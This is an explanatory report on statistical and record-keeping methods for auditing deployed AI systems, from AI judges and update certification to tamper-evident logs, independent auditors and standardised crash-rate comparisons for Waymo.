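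If people have to label outputs anyway, the company could rely on their labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when adding a judge makes the estimate more precise than that. On pairs of chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough, although one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. A judge helps most when about half the answers are correct. By their formula, if the leak rate is 0.5%, a judge would have to be right about 99.5% of the time on both leaks and clean outputs. Their result applies to the medical formula, and prediction-powered inference can do better, as in the example above. With either method, an AI judge is much less useful for rare failures than for common ones.

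*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines human checks with betting. It uses three inexpensive AI judges and a rule for choosing which items people check. In most of its experiments, every item has at least a 5% chance of a human check, so no kind of item is excluded from human review.

The judge can also change, and if its provider updates it, scores may fall even though the product is the same. Li addresses this with an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people labelled before monitoring began. At regular intervals, the current judge rescores an item from this set, and a betting test tracks the gap between its scores and the human labels. Changes to the product don't affect these items, so only a change in the judge can widen or narrow the gap.

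If the product's scores and the anchors both trigger alarms within a set window, Li's rule attributes the alarms to the judge. The rule correctly identified the judge in all 60 runs with a real change of judge, from one Gemini model to another. A stricter prompt for the judge was harder to identify, because it lowered the product's scores too. The rule was right in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second kind of task.

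This rule is not designed to detect two changes at once. If a company updates its product and its judge in the same week, a real decline in the product could look like a change in the judge. A regulator should therefore require the company to keep the judge fixed whenever it updates the product. The anchors also have to stay secret, or the company could tune the judge to give them the same scores as before.

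### Certifying that an update is no worse

After an update, a company often wants to know only whether the new version is worse than the old one. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, September 2026) presents a method for checking this with far fewer human labels. When both versions make the same decision, they are both right or both wrong, so the case adds nothing to the difference between their error rates. People therefore need to label only the cases on which the versions disagree.

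Suppose the retailer runs the old and new versions of its screening tool on the same 20,000 applications, and their results differ on 600, or 3%. The error rate cannot have risen by more than 3 percentage points, even if the new version is wrong in all 600 cases. With a tolerance of 5 points, the retailer could certify the update without reading any of the applications.

With a tolerance of 1 point, recruiters have to read some of the 600. They draw 200 at random and find that the new version was wrong in 90 and the old one in 110. Each application they read stands for three, so the estimated change in the error rate is (90 − 110) × 3 ÷ 20,000 = −0.3 percentage points. An ordinary 95% interval would run from about −0.7 to +0.1. Balachandran's method, DISCERN, uses a wider confidence sequence. It certifies the update once the upper end is below 1 point and raises an alarm once the lower end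 is above zero.

A setting of 5% guarantees that the chance of ever issuing a false verdict is at most 5%, no matter when the company checks the results or stops. The company may use an AI judge to choose which disagreements people read. A bad judge wastes labels but cannot invalidate the result, provided the choice doesn't depend on the correct answer. Reading an application because the applicant complained would break this condition.

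In theory, an auditor who compares the versions before labeling cases needs a number of labels that grows with ρ²/ε², where ρ is the share of cases on which the versions disagree and ε is the tolerance. Without that comparison, the number grows with ρ/ε². At a disagreement rate of 3%, the theoretical reduction in labels is therefore about 33-fold, ignoring constant factors.

Balachandran tested DISCERN on 785 pairs of old and new models, replaying more than 14,000 streams of cases with known correct answers. Most pairs were classifiers of text, documents or images, and 70 were fine-tuned language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The main results at a tolerance of 1 percentage point were as follows.

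| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Streams whose 95% confidence sequence ever excluded the true difference | 1 of 4,290 |
| Updates at least 2 points worse that triggered an alarm within 5,000 cases | 651 of 660 |
| False alarms on updates that were no worse | 0 of 2,406 |
| Harmless updates certified without any labels | 56% |
| Median labels when the versions disagreed on more than 1% of cases | 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling every case |

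The measured saving was thus about seven- to ninefold. Detection was slightly weaker for the language models, where about 92% of the harmful updates triggered an alarm. Compression shows why a company should not judge a change by its purpose. Storing a model's numbers less precisely made almost no difference, while another way of shrinking the model, which an engineer might consider equally safe, typically lowered accuracy by 14 points.

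The method's assumptions exclude many current systems. Each decision must be right or wrong in a way that depends only on the decision itself. That suits a tool that passes or rejects applications, but not an assistant that writes free text, since two different replies may be equally good. Balachandran extends the method to some numerical scores and leaves judged text as an open problem. The company must also be able to run both versions on the same cases, which is impossible once a provider has retired the old model. If the tool can decide differently when given the same application twice, these random disagreements add to the labelling work.

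The cases should also come from a stable stream. When Balachandran changed the mix of cases during the test, the 95% confidence sequence missed the changing value it was estimating in 6.4% of streams with gradual changes and 15.9% of those with sudden bursts. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 cases reduced the misses to 0.01% and 6.5% of the 2,000-case windows, respectively.

DISCERN can cover an unlimited number of updates if each gets a smaller share of the permitted risk than the last. With shares proportional to 1/k², the first update gets 3.0%, the second 0.76% and the tenth 0.03%, and the total never exceeds 5%. This limits false verdicts but not gradual decline over many updates, so the retailer still needs to compare each new version with a fixed early one. A certificate also shows only that the new version is no worse than the old one, so if the old one was in breach, the new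 one may be too.

### When results depend on one another

The calculations so far mostly assume that outputs are independent, but real outputs often come in clusters. If 1,000 replies come from 100 conversations of ten replies each, a customer's phone number that leaks once may leak again in the same conversation. A standard formula corrects for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each cluster and r is the correlation within it. With m = 10 and r = 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so 1,000 replies give about as much information as 270 independent ones, and the interval is almost twice as wide. In the extreme case, where all replies in a conversation leak or none do, 600 clean replies count as only 60 independent observations, and the upper limit rises from 0.5% to 4.9%.

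Clusters also cause false alarms. One conversation with five leaks in a row multiplies a fresh €1 stake by 2⁵ = 32, and the auditor declares a breach at once, even if the long-run rate is below 0.5%. Betting does not require independent outputs, but the chance of a leak, given everything seen so far, must never exceed the rate the auditor is betting against. A cluster breaks that condition because after one leak the next is more likely. Clusters also make false alarms on the cumulative-sum chart more frequent than the calculated run length suggests.

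The Bonferroni correction works under any dependence between tests, but each weekly test must still be valid for clustered data. Dependence between weeks can reduce false alarms. The 93% chance of a false alarm assumes 52 independent weeks, and if every week repeated the same result, it would be 5%. Correcting for the scanner's errors does not remove clustering. If one reviewer labels a whole conversation, a single misunderstanding can produce ten wrong labels. In DISCERN, a hundred disagreements caused by one unusual application form are closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred.

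Careful sampling avoids much of this. The company can count conversations that contain a leak, rather than individual replies, though the threshold must then be set for conversations too. Alternatively, an auditor can wait until the month is over and draw replies one at a time at random from the complete log. Two replies from the same conversation then rarely appear together, and each draw has nearly the same chance of being a leak whatever came before. This gives a sound estimate for that month, but if a fault affected every reply for one week, the estimate is still a poor basis for predicting the next month.

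## Letting outsiders verify the record

No statistical method can make an estimate reliable if the record behind it is false. Suppose the retailer reports that 7% of June's rejections were wrong and supports this with a file of 400 re-read applications, of which its recruiters marked 28 as wrong rejections. An outsider who doubts the figure has four separate questions to answer.

| Question | How the 7% could be false | What would reveal it |
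|---|---|---|
| Is the record unaltered? | In July somebody changed 16 of 44 wrong rejections to "correct", which lowered the rate from 11% to 7% | A tamper-evident log |
| Is it complete? | The tool handled 600 applications that never reached the log | An independent count of applications |
| Was it true when written? | Recruiters entered verdicts without reading the files | Other reviewers reading the same files |
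| Does the result follow from it? | The file contains 44 wrong rejections, but the software skips warehouse jobs when it computes the rate | Recomputing the rate |

Cryptographers had largely worked out how to detect altered records before current AI systems existed. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), which describes a logging system for AI decisions, therefore does not claim to have invented tamper-evident logging. The other three questions are harder, and the usual cryptographic tools only partly address them.

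### Chaining entries together

A tamper-evident log lets others detect whether entries were later changed or deleted. It relies on hashes, short codes that serve as fingerprints because nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same hash.

Storing a fingerprint beside each entry would achieve little, because whoever altered the entry could replace the fingerprint too. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also depends on the one before it. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling and logging what AI agents do, uses the standard formula:

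hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, ‖ joins the two, and H is the hash function. The retailer's log might begin like this, with invented four-character fingerprints (real ones usually have 64 characters).

| Entry | What the software hashes | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application 5001: reject | 7c1e |
| 2 | 7c1e + Application 5002: pass | a94b |
| 3 | a94b + Application 5003: reject | 03d8 |

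If somebody later changes the first entry to "pass", its fingerprint is no longer 7c1e and the second entry no longer matches it. That person can hide the mismatch by recomputing every later fingerprint, but then the last one is no longer 03d8. An auditor can detect this only by comparing the chain with a record of 03d8 made before the change, because the recomputed chain is consistent.

Cutting off the end of the log is even easier, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, therefore stores the chain's length and last fingerprint in a separate file. Its documentation describes this as a local aid, not a remote anchor of trust, since anyone who controls the machine can change both files. The retailer would have to send the last fingerprint to someone outside the company.

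### Proving one entry without sending the whole log

A chain is slow to check because the retailer may have to supply everything that came after an entry to prove that the entry belongs to it. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach estimate that such a proof might take 800 megabytes for a log with 80 million events. Their own system, based on a Merkle tree, needed 3 kilobytes.

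A Merkle tree combines fingerprints in pairs. With eight entries, the software hashes each entry, then hashes neighbouring fingerprints together to get four, then two, then one, called the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the retailer supplies three fingerprints: the one for entry 4, the combined one for entries 1 and 2, and the combined one for entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of these in turn and checks that the final result equals the root.

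Doubling the number of entries adds only one fingerprint to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, 20 fingerprints are enough for a log of a million entries. At 32 bytes each, they total 640 bytes.

The tree also makes it easy to check that new entries were added to a log without changing the old ones. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. In one example, a log grows from four entries to seven. An auditor who kept the old root needs only one more fingerprint, which covers the three new entries. Hashing the old root with this fingerprint gives the new root only if the first four entries are unchanged.

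The proofs protect the record only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that the keeper of a log can tamper with an entry undetected if it knows that nobody will audit that entry. A regulator should therefore request proofs at unpredictable times.

### Timestamps, signatures and deletion

An outside timestamp proves that a root existed by a certain time. The retailer could send each day's root to a timestamping service, which returns a signed statement of the root and the time. *Mandato* uses an ordinary service and plans to move to a "qualified" one under eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic trust services. The law presumes that data with a qualified timestamp are intact, so anyone who alleges later tampering has to prove it. If the retailer also digitally signed each root, it could not later deny issuing it.

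According to *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), an organisation can keep a signed log itself and periodically deposit a fingerprint of it with an outside service. This doesn't require a public blockchain.

A dishonest company could still keep two logs and send the root of one to the regulator and the root of the other to its customers. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not prevent this. Crosby and Wallach suggest that recipients compare the roots they receive, or that the company publish each root where everyone sees the same one. A regulator could easily provide such a place by keeping a public list on its website of every root it receives.

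A log that nobody can change seems to conflict with the duty to delete personal data. *Mandato* addresses this by logging only the fingerprints of sensitive values. The retailer would store an applicant's date of birth elsewhere and disclose it if an auditor needed it. It should hash the date together with a random number, because otherwise anyone could hash every possible date and look for a match. Once it deletes the date and the random number, the fingerprint reveals nothing, and the chain remains valid. Crosby and Wallach also describe a way to delete old entries under an agreed rule, such as "everything older than 15 months", and prove that no other entries were deleted.

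### Finding entries that nobody wrote

Chains, trees and timestamps protect only what reaches the log, and records can go missing by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when two programs wrote to a log at the same time, 9.66% of the records disappeared without warning. With eight programs, 31.32% did. Fingerprints computed afterwards from the surviving records would all have matched.

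Numbering the entries helps only if something other than the log assigns the numbers. If the retailer's website numbers applications as they arrive, a log that goes from 5002 to 5004 has a visible gap. An application that never reaches the log leaves no gap when the log numbers its own entries.

An independent count serves the same purpose. Suppose the website received 20,000 applications in June, but the log contains only 19,400. The company that runs the language model may have its own count, because it bills for each request. The 600 missing applications could push the rate of wrong rejections above the 10% threshold. If the log contains 12,400 rejections, of which 992 (8%) were wrong, and the missing applications were all wrongly rejected too, the true rate is 1,592 of 13,000, or 12.2%.

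Applicants could also help check the log. In the system that Laurie and colleagues describe, anyone who submits a certificate gets a signed receipt. Whoever holds the receipt can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. If the log can't supply it, either the log has malfunctioned or its operator has cheated. The retailer could send every applicant a receipt. If 600 of 20,000 applications were missing and 100 randomly chosen applicants asked for proof, there would be a 95% chance of finding at least one missing application. Few applicants would bother, but a regulator or a consumer group could collect their receipts and request the proofs on their behalf.

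A record can also be intact but cover only part of what it seems to cover. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, cite a company that fingerprinted pages at 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of the page. In 74 cases, the software had stopped exactly at its limit of about 8 megabytes. The fingerprints were correct, but only for the part the software had read. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to specify whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what its author left out and why.

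### Checking whether the entries are true

Crosby and Wallach accept that a user of their system can insert garbage, which the log will preserve. The auditor needs evidence from outside the log to check whether entries were true when they were written.

| Method | Example for the hiring tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access to the live system | The auditor submits applications through the normal website and looks for the results in the log | It does not test how recruiters judged real applications |
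| Test cases that only the auditor holds | The auditor runs 500 applications with known correct answers every quarter | The company sees the cases once the auditor uses them, so the auditor has to keep replacing them |
| Parallel measurement | Outside reviewers re-read some of the same files without seeing the recruiters' verdicts | It is expensive, and competent reviewers can disagree |
| Inspection of the measuring code | The auditor reads the program that draws the sample and computes the rate | It reveals mistakes in the method but not invented data |
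| Comparison with other people's records | The auditor compares the log with rejection letters that applicants kept | The people who respond may not be typical |

Parallel measurement seems the most useful of these for the retailer's error rate. Suppose the recruiters found 44 wrong rejections but recorded only 28, leaving 16 among the 372 files marked "correct". If outside reviewers re-read 100 of the 372, they have more than a 99% chance of finding at least one of the 16, and on average will find about four. One disagreement would not prove dishonesty, so the auditor should decide beforehand how many to tolerate.

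Records from users are more valuable when the company controls everything else. Diakopoulos notes that data real people donate about their experience of an online feed are stronger evidence than results from simulated users. For a hiring tool, a regulator could ask a trade union or job centre to collect decisions from volunteers. These records could reveal whether the company's log differs from the decisions applicants received, but they would not give a reliable error rate, since people with grievances are more likely to volunteer.

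How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. Diakopoulos treats the ability to submit inputs and observe outputs as the minimum. To test whether someone could remove a model's safeguards by retraining it, an auditor needs its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. To check a hiring tool's error rate, an auditor needs the applications and verdicts more than the weights. The auditor may also need access to several companies, because a retailer, for example, cannot grant access to the internals of a language model it doesn't own.

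### Recomputing the result

If the record is sound, checking the arithmetic is fairly simple. The auditor recomputes the rate from the entries and the written definition of the metric, preferably with different software.

Choosing the sample takes more care, and a Merkle tree helps. On 1 July the retailer sends the regulator the root of a tree containing June's 13,000 rejections. After receiving the root, the regulator draws 400 random numbers between 1 and 13,000. The retailer must supply the corresponding applications, each with at most 14 fingerprints to prove its place in the tree. The proofs total less than 180 kilobytes. The retailer cannot substitute easier cases, because it fixed the list before anyone knew which applications the regulator would choose.

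### Checking a figure without seeing the data

Recomputing a figure normally means giving the auditor personal data, and sometimes trade secrets as well. Three techniques can reduce or avoid this.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing why. In a standard example, a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. The friend hides the balls behind his back, decides whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks her if he did. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. Her correct answers convince him without revealing which ball is which colour. A computer can prove in a related way that "7%" is the correct result for the verdicts in a log with a given root, while keeping the verdicts secret.

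Such a proof covers only the calculation, so it would be equally valid if the verdicts were invented. Proving that a particular AI model produced a given answer is much harder, and Ghanem and Al-Bander judge that the method is not yet ready for routine use with the largest models.

Protected hardware is more practical for large models. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or change it. The processor then signs a statement containing the program's fingerprint. An auditor can check that this fingerprint matches the approved measuring program's and accept the result without seeing the data. But the auditor has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and attackers have sometimes extracted secrets from such processors. The signed statement also proves only which program ran, not that the program works well.

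Secure multi-party computation lets several organisations compute a result together without showing each other their data. It is useful when no single organisation may hold all the information, as often happens with discrimination in hiring.

### A fairness monitor on a real job platform

In *Co-designing for Compliance*, He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) developed such a system with InfoJobs, a Spanish job platform, to compare how a hiring system treats different groups without telling the employer each applicant's group. The EU generally bans processing data such as ethnicity. Consent is one exception, but applicants can hardly consent freely when the employer asking is one they want a job from.

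In the design, a trusted third party, such as a research centre, asks applicants for this information after they learn the outcome of their application. It converts each answer into a number and splits the number into two shares. Suppose a woman is coded as 1 and a man as 0, and three applicants have the codes 1, 0 and 1. The third party draws the random numbers 52, 17 and 80. It adds them to the codes and sends the employer the results, 53, 17 and 81, which total 151. It keeps −52, −17 and −80, which total −149. Adding the two totals gives 2, the number of women, although neither organisation now holds any applicant's code. Real systems draw from a far larger range of numbers, so that nobody can work out a code from one share alone. They also need further steps to count, for example, only the women invited to an interview.

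Applicants who decline to answer get a dummy code, so the employer cannot tell who took part. The two organisations' computers then calculate measures such as each group's share of applicants, its selection rate and its selection rate among qualified applicants. On artificial data, the results matched an ordinary calculation to within about one part in a billion.

InfoJobs ran the system on 1,778,532 applications that 687,638 people made between January and June 2024. The run took about 46 minutes on a cluster of up to 12 machines. A data scientist built the system in about five months, with help from colleagues, and spent most of that time combining data sources, precomputing results and designing the display. The team found it harder to help staff interpret the figures correctly than to compute them. The system was of limited use for automatic alerts because it lacked legally suitable thresholds.

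This test covered only the computation. InfoJobs simulated the third party itself and used only age and gender, which applicants had already chosen to give the platform. The test therefore does not show whether two separate organisations could run the system or whether applicants would disclose their ethnicity.

The design also depends on trust. The third party sees each answer before splitting it and must be trusted to delete the original. If it colluded with the employer, the two could reconstruct every answer. He and colleagues also assume that both organisations follow the procedure, even if they are curious about each other's data. This is reasonable for an employer that wants to find its own biases, but a regulator investigating a suspect employer cannot rely on it, because the computation would not stop the employer from supplying false hiring decisions.

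Voluntary answers can mislead even if everyone is honest. Suppose a tool passes 40% of men and 32% of women. If half of the successful women answer the questions but only a quarter of the rejected ones do, the pass rate among women who answered is 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.17) = 48%. If men are equally likely to answer whether or not they pass, their measured rate stays at 40%, and the tool will appear to favour women. He and colleagues suggest several corrections, including a range that allows for the worst case among people who did not answer, but warn that this range may be too wide to be useful.

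Even so, the method could solve a problem that the EU AI Act leaves open. Article 4a lets companies use sensitive data to detect bias but restricts whom they may show it to. With shares, an auditor could obtain the group figures without seeing anyone's ethnicity. Before the Digital Omnibus was final, He and colleagues read the proposed exception as covering only training, validation and testing data. If that reading also holds for the final text, consent through a third party may be the only lawful way to monitor results by ethnicity.

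### Who the auditor answers to, and which model it uses

An auditor with full access can still have reasons not to report what it finds. A firm that the retailer chooses and pays may lose the contract if it reports too many errors. Most outside audits of algorithms work this way, according to Ghanem and Al-Bander. Letting the regulator choose the auditor would remove much of this pressure, even if the retailer still paid the fee. The argument for letting the retailer choose is that it can find a specialist quickly, while a regulator may not know who understands hiring software.

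AI auditors raise a different problem. Suppose the outside firm is financially independent but re-reads the applications with the same language model that the hiring tool uses. If the model undervalues foreign degrees, it will probably approve the rejections that the auditor should question, so the firm's verdicts aren't independent of the tool's.

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading audits from 0 to 3 on three aspects of independence.

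| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited system | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model, instructions and tools | The system's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, with some shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls and could alter |
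| 2 | An outside organisation that the audited company hires and pays | A different model family, vendor and tools, with at most a shared cloud service | Signed logs with an outside witness, which reveal later changes |
| 3 | An auditor appointed and paid by a third party, such as a regulator, with enforceable access | No shared learned component, for example because simple code that anyone can rerun does the checking | Records produced in protected hardware, which also make it hard to invent entries |

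The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If the retailer hires an outside firm (2) that uses the tool's own language model (0) and reads the provider's logs (1), the audit gets 0. An auditor that does not disclose its model gets at most 1 for that aspect. AI may collect evidence at any grade, but a named person has to sign the opinion.

Using several AI auditors helps less when their judgments are correlated. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families counted as only about two independent votes. The calculation is the same as for replies from one conversation: with a correlation of 0.44 between judges, nine judges count as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two.

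They also calculated how often different auditors would catch and report a fault that the audited system had missed, for four types of fault.

| Auditor | Grades for control, AI and evidence | Average over fault types | Worst fault type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 3.0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model, tamper-evident logs | 2, 0, 2 | 29.2% | 8.9% |
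| Regulator's auditor, different AI, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 46.5% | 0% |
| Internal team, different AI, protected hardware | 1, 3, 3 | 55.8% | 51.6% |
| Regulator's auditor, different AI, protected hardware | 3, 3, 3 | 93.0% | 85.9% |

These percentages follow from assumptions, not from observed audits. Among the assumptions Ghanem and Al-Bander make are that 90% of the faults missed by an auditor using the same model are missed by both systems for the same reason, and that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds. They do not count what human auditors would find by themselves. A regulator shouldn't set budgets by these numbers, but it is plausible that hiring an outside firm achieves little if the firm relies on the same model, and that even a fully independent auditor cannot find a fault that somebody has erased from the logs.

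A drawback of taking the lowest grade is that the internal team in the fourth row gets an overall 1, even though in the calculation it does better on its worst fault type than an auditor with 2 in every column, who catches 45.8%. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that their suggested minimum grades are placeholders. Publishing all three grades would give a regulator more information than publishing only the lowest.

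Current rules deal mainly with who controls the auditor. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006:2025 covers bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, meaning an organisation's procedures for developing and using AI. Ghanem and Al-Bander find that the standard governs impartiality but does not address shared models or the quality of evidence. They find the same gap in New York City's definition of an independent auditor.

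Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs but does not require them to be tamper-evident. ETSI's specification goes somewhat further, with encrypted storage, restricted access and unspecified "integrity checks". Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the results, but a company that holds the key can still change them. A regulator could close much of this gap by requiring companies to send it a root every day, which would cost very little.

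### Certificates that update themselves

ETSI describes a "living certificate", which depends on a steady supply of evidence instead of a yearly visit. The provider shares its results through a secure data interface. The certification body's software compares them with the rules of the certification scheme and can renew or revoke the certificate automatically. A buyer could then learn within hours that a hiring tool had failed, instead of relying on a certificate issued months earlier.

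ETSI makes the provider liable for supplying the evidence continuously and for its integrity, and the certifier liable for carrying out the automated assessment impartially and correctly. This division is sensible because each party answers for what it controls. But a technical specification cannot settle liability by itself, and a court would also look at the contract and the general law.

The division also leaves no one clearly responsible for the accuracy of the evidence. If the support assistant's scanner misses half of all leaks, it will measure a true rate of 0.6% as 0.3%. The provider transmits that figure unaltered, the certifier correctly finds it below the threshold, and the certificate remains valid. ETSI does not specify whether "integrity" means only that nobody changed the evidence or also that the evidence is true, so it is unclear whether the provider has breached its duty.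 A certification scheme should make the provider responsible for ensuring that the evidence is true and complete, and should require the certifier to test the scanner with the certifier's own cases.

Repeated tests can raise false alarms, so it would be safer to suspend the certificate after an alarm and let a person decide whether to revoke it than to revoke it automatically. The certificate should also lapse if no results arrive for a fixed number of days. Otherwise, a provider could hide bad results by disconnecting the interface.

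*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a certificate with some of these safeguards. It would be a signed, machine-readable file stating where and for what purpose an organisation may use a system, along with any conditions, an expiry date and the fingerprint of the evidence behind the decision. The issuer would publish each revocation in a public log, so regulators, insurers and buyers would all see the same status. In safety-critical uses, the lower end of the confidence interval for each score would have to exceed the threshold, so a system would be unlikely to qualify through luck on a small sample.

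Saparning argues that outsiders who recompute the fingerprints no longer have to rely on the vendor's word. But a matching fingerprint shows only that the record has not been altered, so outsiders still have to trust that the vendor's original measurements were right. A living certificate would deserve more trust if the certifier also drew its own random sample each month and had its own reviewers check it.

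## Comparing results between systems and over time

A regulator with complete and truthful records can still draw the wrong conclusion from comparing them. Suppose a system gets 1% of easy cases wrong and 5% of hard ones. In January, 10% of its 10,000 cases are hard, and it makes 90 + 50 = 140 errors, a rate of 1.4%. In June, 40% of its 10,000 cases are hard, and it makes 60 + 200 = 260 errors, a rate of 2.6%. The rate has risen because more of the cases are hard, although the system has not changed, as with the retailer's mix of office and warehouse jobs.

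### Standardising to a fixed mix

Standardisation removes the effect of the mix. The analyst measures the error rate in each group of cases, then works out what the total would have been if every month had the same mix:

standardised rate = sum over groups of (share in the fixed mix × error rate in the group)

With the share of hard cases fixed at 25%, the standardised error rate is 2.0% in both months (0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5%). If the error rate on hard cases had risen to 7% by June, the standardised rate would have been 2.5%, and the regulator would have a decline in performance to investigate.

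The same problem affects comparisons between companies. Suppose a competitor's system gets 1.5% of easy cases and 6% of hard ones wrong, but only 10% of its cases are hard. Its overall error rate is 1.95%, which looks better than the first system's 2.6% in June, although the competitor is worse at both kinds of case. On the fixed mix, the competitor's error rate is 2.6% and the first system's is 2.0%.

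When neither system is better on both easy and hard cases, their ranking depends on the mix of the two. A third system, with error rates of 0.5% on easy cases and 8% on hard ones, has a lower overall error rate than the first only if fewer than about 14% of cases are hard. The regulator should therefore fix the mix before anyone sees the results.

Standardisation also needs a record of each case's group, and someone other than the company should be able to check it. If the first company had labelled 1,000 correctly handled easy cases as "hard" in January, its error rate on hard cases would have halved to 2.5%, and its standardised rate would have fallen from 2.0% to 1.5%. Grouping cases by job type or language is safer than relying on the company's own judgement of difficulty. Each group must also be large enough to give a reliable error rate. One error among 20 hard cases is compatible with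 a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 25%, and standardising to a mix with many hard cases magnifies that uncertainty.

A regulator needs the standardised rate to judge the system, but also needs the unadjusted rate to judge how much harm it caused, because 260 people got a wrong result in June.

### Crash reports and miles driven

Driverless cars provide the fullest public example of such comparisons. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety agency, has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* describe the current rules. A company must report a crash within five days if the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it and either somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the car hit a pedestrian or other vulnerable road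 user. The five-day deadline also applies when a driverless car needs towing. Companies report less serious crashes of driverless cars monthly.

These rules changed on 16 June 2025. Before then, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to report any driverless crash that damaged property. Companies now have to report a minor driverless crash only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the driverless car did the striking. NHTSA also stopped requiring companies with nothing to report to confirm this each month, so a month without a report may now mean either that there were no crashes to report or that a report is missing. Consumer Reports objected that companies no longer have to report some tow-away crashes involving cars with driver assistance. In 2026 NHTSA considered 14 sets of comments and left the revised rules unchanged.

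NHTSA designed the reports to find defects, and a description of each crash may be enough for that. Comparing crash rates also requires the number of miles driven, which no national rule requires companies to disclose. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. It counted 16 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars that were serious enough to report to the police in 2023, and 47 in 2024. The cars' mileage grew from 9 million to 40 million over the same period, so the rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 crashes per million miles. For other companies, the study could count crashes but not calculate rates.

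Crash rates are also more precise when they are based on more miles. Two crashes in 1 million miles and 200 in 100 million are both 2 per million, but the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 to 7.2 per million in the first case and 1.7 to 2.3 in the second. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's rate was based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, so its 95% confidence interval is about 0.4 to 13 per million miles, compared with a human rate of 3.5.

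A count of zero needs the same caution. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the study's 50 million miles, but at the human rate they would have been expected to have only about 1.1, with about a one in three chance of having none. Waymo acknowledges that it has not yet driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes.

The same applies to AI systems other than vehicles. Suppose one company reports 12 incidents in 3 million tasks carried out by its AI agents, and another reports 4 incidents in 200,000 tasks. The first company has more incidents but a lower rate, at 4 per million tasks compared with 20.

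### How Waymo reached 82%

Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The rate was 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, which works out to about 182 crashes instead of 1,023.

Waymo takes its own crash count from its reports to NHTSA. The count includes every crash, regardless of fault, in which anyone inside or outside the car was hurt, provided the Waymo was not parked and made contact with another road user or object. For the human figure, Waymo starts with crashes that police recorded in the areas where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It divides that number by the miles people drove there, then makes two adjustments.

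The first adjustment is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so 68 injury crashes in police records represent about 100 that occurred.

The second is a form of standardisation. Taxis spend more time in busy districts, where all drivers crash more often. If people have 2 crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 6 downtown, and drive 80% of their miles in the suburbs, their overall rate is 2.8. A taxi fleet that drives 70% of its miles downtown should instead be compared with a human rate of 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 6 = 4.8. Waymo makes this adjustment using map squares of about half a square mile. When it introduced the method in October 2024, the human injury rate it used for comparison rose 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025).

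Both adjustments are reasonable, and both favour Waymo. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%. If the location adjustment still adds 29% to the human rate, removing it too would leave a reduction of about 66%. The exact figure therefore depends on Waymo's choices, but its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers with or without these adjustments.

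Waymo also has to use the same unit for its own cars and for human drivers. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash per 200 miles but one crashed car per 100 miles. Waymo counts its own crashed cars, so it must compare them with the number of human-driven vehicles that crashed. In national figures for 2022, human drivers had 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so using the crash rate by mistake would make driverless cars look much worse.

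Waymo still cannot adjust for the higher crash rates late at night, because public mileage data do not show when people drive. Its cars also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Of the 64 driverless Waymos in crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged reportable, 31 had nobody inside. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployment also fell by 82%. Empty cars are therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference.

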